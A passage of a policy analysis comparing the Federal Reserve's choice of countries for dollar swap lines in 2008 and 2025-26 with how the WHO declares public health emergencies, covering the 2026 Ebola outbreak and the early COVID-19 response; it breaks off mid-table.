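Bernanke had also consulted the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, and the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice. He reported that they considered these the right four countries "both from an economic perspective and a diplomatic perspective", and thought the Fed should probably stop there. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed did not think the Fed should use the State Department's views as criteria, and he worried that rejected countries would band together and demand the same access.

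Plosser called the plan "a very slippery slope" but voted for it, and the decision was unanimous. The committee insisted on approving any further countries itself. Sheets assured members that the staff had done everything possible to discourage more requests. When the Fed published the transcript, it blacked out the names of some of the other applicants.

### Why Brazil and not India?

Most political economists start with American self-interest when explaining who got swap lines. If banks in a country owe American banks a lot of money, a dollar shortage there can cause losses at the American banks. Sahasrabuddhe accepts that US banks' exposure to a country was a key predictor of whether it got a line, but India and New Zealand fit this pattern badly. India did not get a line, though US banks had more at stake there than in several countries that did. New Zealand got one despite ranking near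 the bottom in US bank exposure.

Economic size also doesn't easily explain why New Zealand received a swap line and India did not. India's output, too, exceeded $1 trillion, while New Zealand's was far smaller. Sheets told the committee that India would be the next country with a case for a line, but that its financial system was less developed and less integrated with the rest of the world. That argument is weaker if India needed dollars, and Sahasrabuddhe places India, along with Chile, Iceland and Turkey, among the 15 economies with the largest dollar shortages.

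Protecting US monetary policy is a better explanation for the unlimited lines. In 2008, many American corporate loans and mortgages had interest rates tied to Libor, a benchmark that a panel of large banks set each morning in London. European banks that were struggling to borrow dollars reported higher rates, so American borrowers could pay more even while the Fed was cutting its own rate. Bernanke later told Congress that the expanded lines had eased conditions abroad "that were spilling over into our own funding markets". On this view, the Fed lent to the ECB and the Bank of England partly to regain control over US interest rates. That reasoning applies much less to Brazil or New Zealand, whose banks had little influence on Libor.

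The Fed had another domestic reason to help countries with large reserves. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, pointed out that they might otherwise sell large blocks of bonds issued by US mortgage agencies, which would raise the cost of American mortgages. This reason applies to Brazil and South Korea, but it would also apply to India, which held reserves too.

Sahasrabuddhe herself emphasizes trust between individuals. She interviewed Bernanke and his counterparts from the euro area, Britain, Japan and India, and many said that personal relationships mattered. Central bankers from rich countries met regularly at private dinners in Basel, where the BIS is based. When the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wanted the lines reopened in May 2010, he phoned Bernanke and made what Bernanke called "a personal appeal". The governors of the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan phoned the next morning.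 Mexico's governor, Guillermo Ortiz, was close to Sheets and well liked at the Fed. India's governor, Duvvuri Subbarao, had come from the finance ministry only in September 2008 and knew few people in these circles.

The interviews are good evidence of how leaders arranged the lines so quickly, but weaker evidence of why some countries missed out. Central bankers looking back on a success have reason to credit their friendships. The governors who knew each other best also came from the countries with the biggest banks, so the effects of trust and exposure are hard to separate. The book also misreads the transcript when it presents Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed as arguing that it would be "an insult to these four parties" to refuse them a line. Fisher was answering Lacker's suggestion that the Fed lend against their Treasuries instead of their currencies, and he was calling the demand for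 better collateral an insult.

Iceland's case is also inconclusive. Sahasrabuddhe reports that central bankers in Sweden, Britain and New York had stopped trusting Iceland's central bank governor, Davíð Oddsson, a former prime minister. But the numbers Sheets gave the committee would have been enough reason to refuse Iceland, whoever ran its central bank.

Political closeness is the explanation most relevant to recent disputes. Geopolitics was an explicit part of the Fed's reasoning in the 2007 and 2008 transcripts, although Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* argues that it was not. Bernanke cited the diplomatic view, and Fisher supported the four countries' lines partly on grounds of national security in Mexico's case and trade negotiations in South Korea's. Still, members spent far more time on financial spillovers, repayment and precedent than on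 foreign policy, and nobody proposed a line as a reward to an ally.

Exposure, size and monetary policy explain most of the list, but not why Brazil got a swap line and India did not. Fisher called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot", and a former Fed employee who had helped run the lines told Sahasrabuddhe, "I don’t know why they got a swap".

### What everyone else relied on

*Where's My Swap Line?* (Mehrling, 2021) describes three tiers of access to emergency dollars. Countries in the first tier have a swap line. Those in the second have collateral that the Fed will take, which in practice means Treasuries. Those in the third have neither.

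The second tier barely existed in 2008. Countries without a swap line could sell their reserves, find another central bank willing to help, or go to the IMF. At the October meeting, Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed suggested that the Fed lend against Treasuries to any country that held enough of them at the New York Fed. The committee would then not have had to judge whether Chile deserved a line. The FIMA repo facility of 2020 works much like this.

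India got a dollar line from another central bank, the Bank of Japan, which Sahasrabuddhe attributes partly to the friendship between Subbarao and its governor, Masaaki Shirakawa. Hungary could borrow up to €5 billion from the ECB against euro bonds. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and the government signed an agreement with the IMF on 24 October.

Sheets put the IMF's total lending capacity at about $250 billion, so the Fed's four new lines, worth $120 billion, equalled almost half of it. The two institutions coordinated their announcements because the IMF was about to launch a short-term facility with few conditions, and the Fed wanted somewhere to send the countries it refused. But governments often avoid the IMF even when its conditions are light, because asking for its help suggests that they are in trouble. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official, writes in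 OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* that an IMF credit line created in 2020 has attracted only Chile, though its terms are close to those of the Fed's lines for emerging economies.

The IMF can also create reserves, called special drawing rights. In August 2021 it issued $650 billion of them, of which about $275 billion went to emerging and developing countries. As Mehrling explains, a country cannot pay its dollar debts with them directly. It must first exchange them for dollars with another country that has dollars to spare, whereas a borrower can spend the Fed's dollars at once.

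China has built a large network of swap lines since 2009. Sobel considers many of them effectively bailouts, because borrowers such as Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Argentina and Egypt have used them for purposes other than short-term needs, sometimes at steep interest rates. The terms are mostly secret. Renminbi lines also help less in a dollar panic, because few outsiders can freely convert the currency or want to hold it.

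### Bailouts for foreign banks, and the Fed's answer

Critics in the United States objected that unelected officials had lent half a trillion dollars abroad without a vote in Congress. At a hearing, the Florida congressman Alan Grayson asked Bernanke which foreign banks had received the money. Bernanke said, "I don't know", since the foreign central banks had chosen the recipients. Gerald O'Driscoll, formerly of the Dallas Fed, called the arrangement "troublesome in a democracy".

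The secrecy that helped the Fed act quickly made this worse. Bernanke, Kohn, Kevin Warsh and Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, often worked out proposals together. Because Geithner did not sit on the Fed's Board, only three of them counted towards the threshold at which the law requires an open meeting. Central bankers argue that negotiating a swap line in public could have alarmed markets. They are probably right, but that justifies secrecy only for days or weeks, and the Fed kept its transcripts closed for years.

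Moral hazard is the risk that people take bigger gambles because they expect someone else to rescue them. Mervyn King, who led the Bank of England, initially opposed emergency lending to banks for this reason. Geithner came close to the same criticism at the October 2008 meeting, when he said Europe had let its banks become very large, with big debts in dollars and "no plans" to meet their dollar needs in a crisis. The four emerging economies had been more careful and held large dollar reserves. Yet the euro area and Switzerland had unlimited lines, while Mexico needed permission to borrow each $5 billion. Other countries could reasonably have concluded that being too big to refuse would get them better access to dollars than being careful would.

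The Fed usually defends its decisions by saying that it acts within a domestic mandate. Congress has told it to pursue stable prices and maximum employment in the United States, and a dollar shortage abroad can threaten both. Geithner told the committee that it had an interest in helping other countries but no obligation to do so. A foreign central bank that bears the losses has a reason to supervise its banks more strictly, but a swap line can still create moral hazard because those banks benefit from it.

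The Fed's domestic mandate is a better defense against American critics than against foreign ones. If the Fed may lend only when the United States gains, a small country in severe trouble has no claim to its dollars, however well it has managed its economy. A country that controlled an AI model others needed in an emergency could reason the same way. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger wanted to give foreigners a say, either by adding international members to the Federal Open Market Committee or by eventually moving the task to the BIS. Mehrling thinks American political traditions stood in the way.

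### Argentina, the Gulf states and the Treasury's own fund

The US Treasury can also arrange currency swaps, and since 2025 it has used this power more openly for foreign policy. The money comes from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which holds around $218 billion. The Treasury Secretary controls the fund, under the president. Unlike the Fed, the fund cannot create dollars. For most of its history, it was used mainly to support countries until an IMF loan arrived.

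In 2025, the Treasury announced a $20 billion swap framework for Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is an ally of Donald Trump. The peso was falling and Milei faced difficult legislative elections. The lender was the Treasury, not the Fed. Sobel notes that Argentina must negotiate any draw, so $20 billion is the maximum it can borrow, not the amount lent.

The Gulf requests are harder to separate from the Fed. During the war with Iran in April 2026, the central bank governor of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Khaled Mohamed Balama, suggested a swap line to both Fed and Treasury officials in Washington, according to Fortune (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 April that many Gulf allies had asked for one. He told reporters that swap lines, whether from the Fed or the Treasury, were meant to keep dollar markets orderly and prevent disorderly sales of US assets, as Treasury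 & Risk (2026) reported. Two days later he argued that more lines would also strengthen the dollar's dominance, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar’s Role* (2026).

The UAE does not appear to have been short of dollars. Sobel points out that it has ample resources and could borrow from the FIMA facility if it needed cash. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, more or less confirmed this in May when he said of the request, "It is an elite matter. It is not about bailing out." He named the five central banks with permanent Fed lines as the group his country wanted to join. The case is weak by the criteria of October 2008, under which a line is supposed to relieve a shortage that could spread to the United States.

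The UAE had not received a swap line from the Fed or the Treasury by 16 June, according to *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (Bove, 2026), and none appears to have been announced by early December. The article quotes the Peterson Institute, a think tank whose researchers want the Treasury to use only its own fund for political swaps. They fear that if the administration can direct the Fed's lending, foreign governments will trust the dollar less and hold less of it.

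Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, has given some cause for concern. At his Senate confirmation hearing in April, he said the Fed should set interest rates independently, but that its officials were "not entitled to the same special deference in areas affecting international finance". That could mean only the kind of consultation Bernanke had with Paulson and Rice in 2008, when Warsh was on the committee, voted for the four lines, and wanted a high bar for any others. It could also mean that the Fed would open a line because the White House asked for one.

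### Borrowing dollars to buy yen

The first clear test of Warsh's position involved the FIMA facility. On 31 July 2026, the US Treasury and Japan's finance ministry bought yen together to support the currency, which they had not done since 1998. Two days later, Bessent called on the Fed to raise the $60 billion limit on what each country can borrow from the facility. Japan then announced plans to use FIMA loans for future purchases of yen.

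To buy yen, Japan needs dollars to sell. It has about $1 trillion in reserves, mostly Treasuries, but selling those would tend to raise the interest rate the US government pays on its debt. With a FIMA loan, Japan keeps its Treasuries and the Fed supplies newly created dollars. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) objects that a higher limit would let a foreign government temporarily decide the size of the Fed's balance sheet. A subcommittee of three (the chair, the vice chair and the president of the New York Fed) decides whether to raise the limit, although a majority of the full committee could take back that decision. The limit was still $60 billion when the article appeared on 22 August.

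Bessent has a partial precedent in the facility, which the Fed created to discourage sales of Treasuries. But the Fed was protecting a market already in trouble, while Japan in 2026 wanted to change an exchange rate. In 2008, Fed governor Randall Kroszner warned that countries might use swap dollars to support their currencies and said the committee would not be comfortable with that.

### The ECB looks for more partners

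While Washington debated who should get dollars, the ECB was making euros easier to get. In February 2026, it made its repo facility for foreign central banks permanent and opened it to central banks worldwide. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Lagarde*, ECB president Christine Lagarde said in Frankfurt on 20 November that more than 30 had shown interest. She also promised to make the ECB's swap lines more accessible. Koroes (2026) reported the same day, in *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*, that the bank would review its rules for them over the coming months.

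Lagarde's justification for this was similar to the Fed's for its own lines, which was that they are a way to keep foreign crises from spilling back home. She also said the lines encourage central banks to hold euro assets in normal times, which resembles Bessent's argument about the dollar. But the ECB is widening access through a general facility, while the Gulf states were negotiating individually with an administration that had just helped a political ally. Euros would be of limited use, though, to a bank with dollar debts.

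## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

A swap line needs a vote at the Fed and an agreement with one foreign central bank. Declaring a PHEIC takes a longer chain of decisions, which starts in the country with the outbreak, and the WHO controls only the last part. The Ebola epidemic that the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) reported in May 2026 is a useful example, partly because Tedros took the final steps in an order that no Director-General had used before.

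### From the first cases to Geneva

On 5 May 2026, the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in Congo's Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. Investigators went to the area, and on 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. The government declared an outbreak the same day. These dates come from the WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), the first weekly report on the epidemic.

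Under the IHR, the affected country makes the first assessment. Annex 2 of the regulations gives it four questions to answer:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, according to *Global Public Health Security*. It must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza at once, without going through the questions.

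The 24 hours start only when officials have assessed the event, and in Ituri most of the delay came before that. Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous pathogens, said on 20 May that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, gives several reasons why nobody had noticed. The early symptoms resemble malaria and typhoid. The usual test was designed for the more common Zaire type of Ebola and missed this type, Bundibugyo. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres, out of a war zone, to the only laboratory in the country that could test for it. In September, a Deutsche Welle report on allAfrica, *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), also criticised the Congolese authorities' response, but they could not notify the WHO of the virus before their tests detected it.

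Annex 2 sets a low threshold for reporting. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* applied the four questions to 175 events. The investigators who answered them judged that 124 events (71%) met the threshold, but a panel of experts considered only 46 (26%) to be of international concern. That many false alarms is probably acceptable in a first filter, as long as governments aren't afraid to report. To reassure them, the IHR keep most notifications confidential until the WHO declares an emergency, with exceptions for cases such as confirmed international spread. As a result, other countries may hear about an outbreak later than they would like. Anyone copying the IHR for AI incidents would face the same trade-off.

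The WHO can ask a government to verify a news report or rumour without waiting for a notification, and the government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government declines, the WHO can tell other countries what it knows. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the latest amendments to the IHR, under which the WHO should share this information when the risk is serious enough. Previously, sharing it was optional.

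### Who decides, and on what grounds

The Director-General uses a different test from the four questions. Under Article 1 of the IHR, an event is a PHEIC if he determines that it is extraordinary, that it poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and that it may require a coordinated international response. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, "disease" covers any condition that threatens human health, whatever its source. A chemical or radioactive leak could therefore qualify in principle.

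On 17 May, Tedros addressed each of the three conditions in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The DRC then had only eight confirmed cases, and 246 suspected ones. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and people were dying in unexplained clusters across Ituri, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. He considered that extraordinary, particularly because there was no vaccine. The disease had already crossed into Uganda, where two travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in the capital, Kampala, within 24 hours. The affected countries also needed international help to find out how far the disease had spread and to control it.

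Under Article 12, the Director-General forms a preliminary view on whether the event is a PHEIC and consults the affected state. If they agree, he asks the Emergency Committee what to recommend to governments. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must also get the committee's opinion on whether the event is a PHEIC. He makes the final decision, so a government that objects can delay a declaration but not veto it.

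Until 2026, every Director-General convened the committee before declaring an emergency. Tedros instead consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and declared the emergency on a Sunday, two days before the committee met. He told reporters on 20 May that he had done so because of "the need for urgent action" (WHO, 2026). Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General has to consider, so a lawyer reading it strictly could argue that he acted too early. That argument would have had little practical effect, because both governments had cooperated and the committee backed him on 19 May.

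The shortcut saved only two days. Committees can meet quickly when a Director-General wants them to. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that the first committee, on H1N1 influenza in April 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. The Director-General declared a PHEIC the day the committee met, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

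Delays have been much longer when the Director-General convened the committee late or the committee advised waiting. In 2014, the committee first met on Ebola in West Africa more than four months after the WHO had published news of the outbreak. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the DRC in 2018, it did not recommend a PHEIC until its fourth meeting, more than 11 months into the outbreak. When the Director-General declares first, a hesitant committee cannot delay the declaration, at least if the affected states agree with him.

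### Sixty-six committee statements

These hesitations are harder to defend because the committees applied the criteria inconsistently. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read the official statements from all 66 committee meetings up to early 2020, which dealt with nine outbreaks. For each statement, they recorded which of the three criteria the committee cited for or against a PHEIC, and in what words. They also recorded other factors, such as gaps in knowledge about a disease, upcoming mass gatherings and difficult working conditions.

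They found that committees had recommended a PHEIC without citing all the criteria, and had advised against one when the criteria seemed to be met. The committee that recommended a PHEIC over Zika in February 2016 did not explicitly mention any of the three criteria in its statement. Later that year, the yellow fever committee described a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but advised against a PHEIC.

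The committees also interpreted individual criteria in different ways:

- **Extraordinary event.** Committees cited poor knowledge of the virus as a reason to call H1N1 and Zika extraordinary. The committee on MERS, a new coronavirus that had spread from the Middle East and infected 186 people in South Korea, met ten times and never called it extraordinary.
- **International spread.** In some cases, a risk of spread was enough, while in others the committee seemed to want proof that it had happened. The committee on polio treated the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to keep the emergency going. The one on MERS did not count it as a factor, although most MERS cases were in the Middle East.
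- **Coordinated response.** For H1N1, polio and Ebola in West Africa, this criterion was satisfied if the outbreak needed international coordination. In another Ebola outbreak, in 2018, the committee thought a PHEIC unnecessary because the existing response was already "rapid and comprehensive".

On 14 June 2019, the committee met to discuss the Ebola outbreak in the DRC. It called the event extraordinary, acknowledged that the disease had spread to Uganda and asked other countries for more money and support, but concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. A month later, the committee decided that the outbreak did meet them.

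Mullen and colleagues studied only the written statements, not the press conferences, where the chair sometimes explained more. A criterion missing from a statement may well have been discussed at the meeting. But the statements are the only formal explanation governments get when deciding how seriously to take a declaration.

Some of the inconsistency probably arose because committees worried about how governments would respond to a declaration. Several statements mention the danger of travel and trade restrictions, which can isolate an affected country and make it harder to get staff and supplies in. Mullen and colleagues argue that committees should judge only the technical evidence and leave the problem of restrictions to other parts of the WHO. They also recommend adding lawyers to the committees and writing guidelines for each criterion. They are right that a committee should say which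 criterion is missing when it advises against an emergency. Their division between science and politics is less convincing, because the IHR require the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic, and because a declaration that is likely to cut off a country in need of help also has consequences for health.

### What a declaration changes

A PHEIC has three main practical effects, according to the WHO staff who described its first use in 2009. All states receive information about the event, the committee starts advising the Director-General, and he issues temporary recommendations. The recommendations expire after three months unless he renews them.

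The WHO issued its formal recommendations on Ebola on 22 May, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Tedros had published general advice with the declaration five days earlier, but the formal recommendations had to wait for the committee. The WHO asked the DRC and Uganda to investigate suspicious cases within 24 hours, follow every contact of a patient for 21 days and screen travellers leaving the country. It asked neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and response teams, and countries farther away mainly to detect sick travellers and inform the public. For now, it recommended against suspending flights or refusing entry to people from the affected countries.

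As in 2020, governments faced no sanctions for going further than the WHO recommended, though they were supposed to have scientific grounds and give the WHO their reasons. In May 2026, the United States barred citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan from entering, according to Anderson, although the WHO had said that closing borders has "no basis in science" and drives people to unmonitored crossings. Uganda, by contrast, postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

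Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, complained that the WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand how the IHR work: "We don't replace the country's work, we only support them." Rubio was right that the virus had spread for weeks or months before anyone identified it. But the WHO declared an emergency 12 days after the first alert and two days after the laboratory result, which is very fast by its past standards. When reporters asked whether US cuts to disease surveillance in the DRC had contributed to the delay, Tedros declined to blame them and pointed to the war and the wrong tests.

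A PHEIC also doesn't automatically provide money. By 20 May, Tedros had released $3.9 million from the WHO's contingency fund. On 5 June, the WHO and the African Union's health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), published a $518 million plan for the continent, which they had to ask donors to fund. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), an outbreak update, reports the appeal and 515 confirmed cases in the DRC, ten times as many as on 20 May.

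| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | WHO action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | PHEIC declared on 17 May |
| 20 May | 51 | Committee meeting on 19 May, recommendations on 22 May |
| 6 June | 515 | Appeal for $518 million on 5 June |
| 12 August | 4,665 | Second committee meeting |
| 17 November | 11,613 | Third committee meeting, PHEIC continued on 18 November |

The WHO said that by August the epidemic was the largest Ebola outbreak the DRC had ever reported and was growing faster than any previous one anywhere. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November. Cases had declined slightly in some areas, but transmission was still high overall. According to the WHO, 452 of the 720 deaths the DRC reported in the three weeks to mid-November occurred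 outside treatment centres. Health workers were therefore still finding many patients too late or not at all.

The same declaration covered Uganda, where the outcome was very different. Uganda had 19 confirmed cases by early June, some among contacts and health workers. When the committee met again in August, the country had detected no new cases since 16 July, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its government for this. By mid-November, Kenya and Nigeria, which reported cases later, had started the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

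The alarm probably explains little of the contrast, since it reached both governments at the same time. Uganda had a small number of cases that it could trace to the DRC. In Ituri, the virus may already have been spreading for several months, fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people, and responders often could not reach patients safely. A vaccine might have offset some of these disadvantages, but in May the WHO expected that doses of the most promising candidate would take six to nine months to be ready even for a trial.

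The WHO's 2022 declaration of a PHEIC for mpox did not get vaccines to the country that needed them most. Wealthy countries vaccinated their own populations while the DRC, at the centre of the disease, had no doses. A new variant spread there in 2023, and the WHO declared a second emergency in August 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a review of this history by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The panel's co-chair, Helen Clark, said that by the time of a declaration "we're already acting too late for so many people". She wants more money for local health care so that fewer outbreaks become emergencies. That would help, but it would not have solved the problem in 2022, when the outbreak was known and the doses went to wealthy countries.

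Africa CDC can now declare its own emergency, called a public health emergency of continental security, and did so for mpox in 2024. *From PHEIC to PHECs* defends this power, citing complaints about how the WHO's committees choose their members and apply the criteria. A declaration from Africa CDC may get African governments to act sooner but, like the WHO's, it does not provide vaccine doses.

### The 2024 amendments and the states that rejected them

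The World Health Assembly amended the IHR in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The best known is a new level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, a PHEIC has to involve a communicable disease and meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
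- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and closer international action that involves the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the Director-General can act before the harm occurs. The Ebola epidemic was the first PHEIC for which Tedros announced whether the new level applied. He concluded that it was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed. At the time, the WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low worldwide.

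After the COVID-19 committee split almost evenly in January 2020, Tedros asked for an intermediate level below a PHEIC, because a choice between full alarm and none made it harder to warn early. Governments instead added a level above it, which gives him a formal way to do what he did in March 2020, when he called COVID-19 a pandemic although the IHR had no such category. *To tier or not to tier* describes this as a ratchet effect, in which an international organisation uses an exceptional power in a crisis and its members later write that power into law. The opposite happened after the 2009 influenza pandemic, when a backlash led the WHO to separate its global influenza phases from the actions expected of countries.

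The new pandemic emergency level carries hardly any legal consequences of its own and is useful mainly as a signal. Most of the amended articles apply equally to every PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency".

Other amendments address the supply shortages of earlier emergencies. During a PHEIC, the WHO must now assess which medical products countries need, work to remove barriers to getting them, and help states expand production on request. States must also assist one another on request, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". The amendments set up a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to help pay for the IHR, especially in developing countries. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, welcomes these changes but considers the WHO's authority to act on them limited. The WHO still cannot order a company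 to sell vaccines or a government to release them.

Each country must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. Countries already had a focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, but its job is to pass on information. The WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), a letter to governments, advises that the new authority should have enough staff, money and access to senior leaders to get several ministries to work together. The authority could shorten the delay between alarm and action if governments give it real power. But one body may fill both roles, so a government could also comply by just adding the new title to its existing focal point.

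The amendments do not apply to states that rejected them in time. The United States did so in July 2025, in a joint announcement by Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A state that rejects an amendment normally remains bound by the previous version of the IHR. But countries are bound by the IHR mainly as WHO members, and the US withdrawal from the WHO became final in January 2026, so it is doubtful whether even the older version still covers the United States. If it does not, the United States had no duty under the IHR to justify its entry ban in May.

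Two versions of the rules now exist for everyone else. In its letter, the WHO confirms that several states rejected the amendments and that others had until 19 September 2026 to adapt their laws. It asks governments to accept both old and new vaccination certificates and ship health forms in the meantime. These problems are manageable, but the absence of the United States is more serious because the WHO can count less on early information from American laboratories.

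### The unfinished annex on pathogens and benefits

The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to address the problem that the mpox vaccines exposed. The Assembly has not yet adopted the agreement's central part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign the agreement until it does. Under the annex, countries would commit to sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly. In return, they would get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

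If the annex works, it would bring the WHO slightly closer to the backstop pattern. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are meant to make 20% of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The WHO could then distribute supplies as well as give advice. But it would depend on contracts with manufacturers, who would have to produce the doses first, whereas the Fed can create dollars itself.

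Those contracts are among the main points of dispute. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, but they differ on who holds the samples and data, the conditions under which others can use them, and when a company's obligations begin. Some governments want the annex to contain complete standard contracts, while others want it to set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

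The Assembly was supposed to settle this in May 2026, but on 22 May, the day Tedros issued the Ebola recommendations, it gave negotiators another year. They met again in September without reaching consensus, even on which pathogens the system should cover. Delegates said positions were moving closer, and some saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After another round in November, governments reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

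## What happened between December 2019 and March 2020

For COVID-19, Tedros waited for the Emergency Committee to recommend a PHEIC, a step he later skipped for Ebola. The committee did so only at its second meeting. The fullest record of those weeks comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which Tedros set up at the request of the World Health Assembly. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired the Panel. It built a day-by-day chronology from published studies, government submissions, interviews and the WHO's internal documents.

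### What China told the WHO

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating patients for a pneumonia that did not respond to the usual drugs. They sent samples to commercial laboratories, and by 27 December one company had pieced together most of the genome of a new virus. It closely resembled SARS, a coronavirus that had killed 774 people in 2003. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of the notices the next morning.

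The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December in three ways. Taiwan's health authorities saw the news reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. A system that scans the internet for signs of disease picked up a translation of the article. The WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission, which described 27 cases. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government under the IHR.

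The WHO's regional office asked China for details on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. Chinese officials first briefed the WHO that day, on 44 cases. The WHO posted about the outbreak on Twitter on 4 January and alerted every government on 5 January. The alert came five days after a local news story, which was quick by past standards. The first SARS cases appeared in mid-November 2002, but the WHO received its first report only on 10 February 2003, according to *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

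China was much slower to share what its scientists knew about the virus. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports what the Associated Press found in internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the full genome by 2 January, but China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. By 5 January, two other government laboratories and a team in Shanghai under Zhang Yongzhen had the sequence too. Zhang published it on 11 January without waiting for the authorities, and the government laboratories released theirs the next day.

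Other countries needed the sequence to test for the disease. Scientists in Bangkok worked out that a sick traveller from Wuhan had a new coronavirus, but they had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. The WHO published its first instructions for a test on 13 January, two days after Zhang's release. If China had released the genome in the first week of January, laboratories could probably have started testing about a week earlier.

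China took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, told colleagues that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergency programme, wanted to press Beijing harder. In public, the WHO thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately". The Associated Press concluded that the WHO had flattered China in the hope of getting more information, rather than colluded with it. The recordings are strong evidence of frustration inside the WHO but weaker evidence that flattery was the right tactic, since the data still came late. The officials named declined to comment without hearing the recordings, which the reporters withheld to protect their sources.

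Officials at those meetings also complained that China was technically meeting its obligations. If so, the IHR were part of the problem. Sudhvir Singh, an adviser to the Panel who led a legal study of its chronology, says in the Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021) that the IHR's obligations "are not precise enough". The IHR set a 24-hour deadline for notifying an event, but none for sharing a genome or a list of patients.

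The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), another Associated Press investigation, reports that by mid-January Chinese leaders had privately decided they were probably facing a pandemic and had ordered preparations, while playing down the danger in public. People could leave Wuhan with few restrictions until 23 January. Later Chinese data suggest that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January.

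### Could people catch it from each other?

The evidence suggested from the start that people could catch the virus from each other, not only from animals at a market, and so it might not stay a local problem. One woman who fell ill in December had visited the Wuhan seafood market, but her husband and son had not, and their chest scans looked like hers. Later studies linked only 55 to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market.

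The WHO's statements on the subject were cautious and sometimes confusing:

| Date in January 2020 | Statement |
|---|---|
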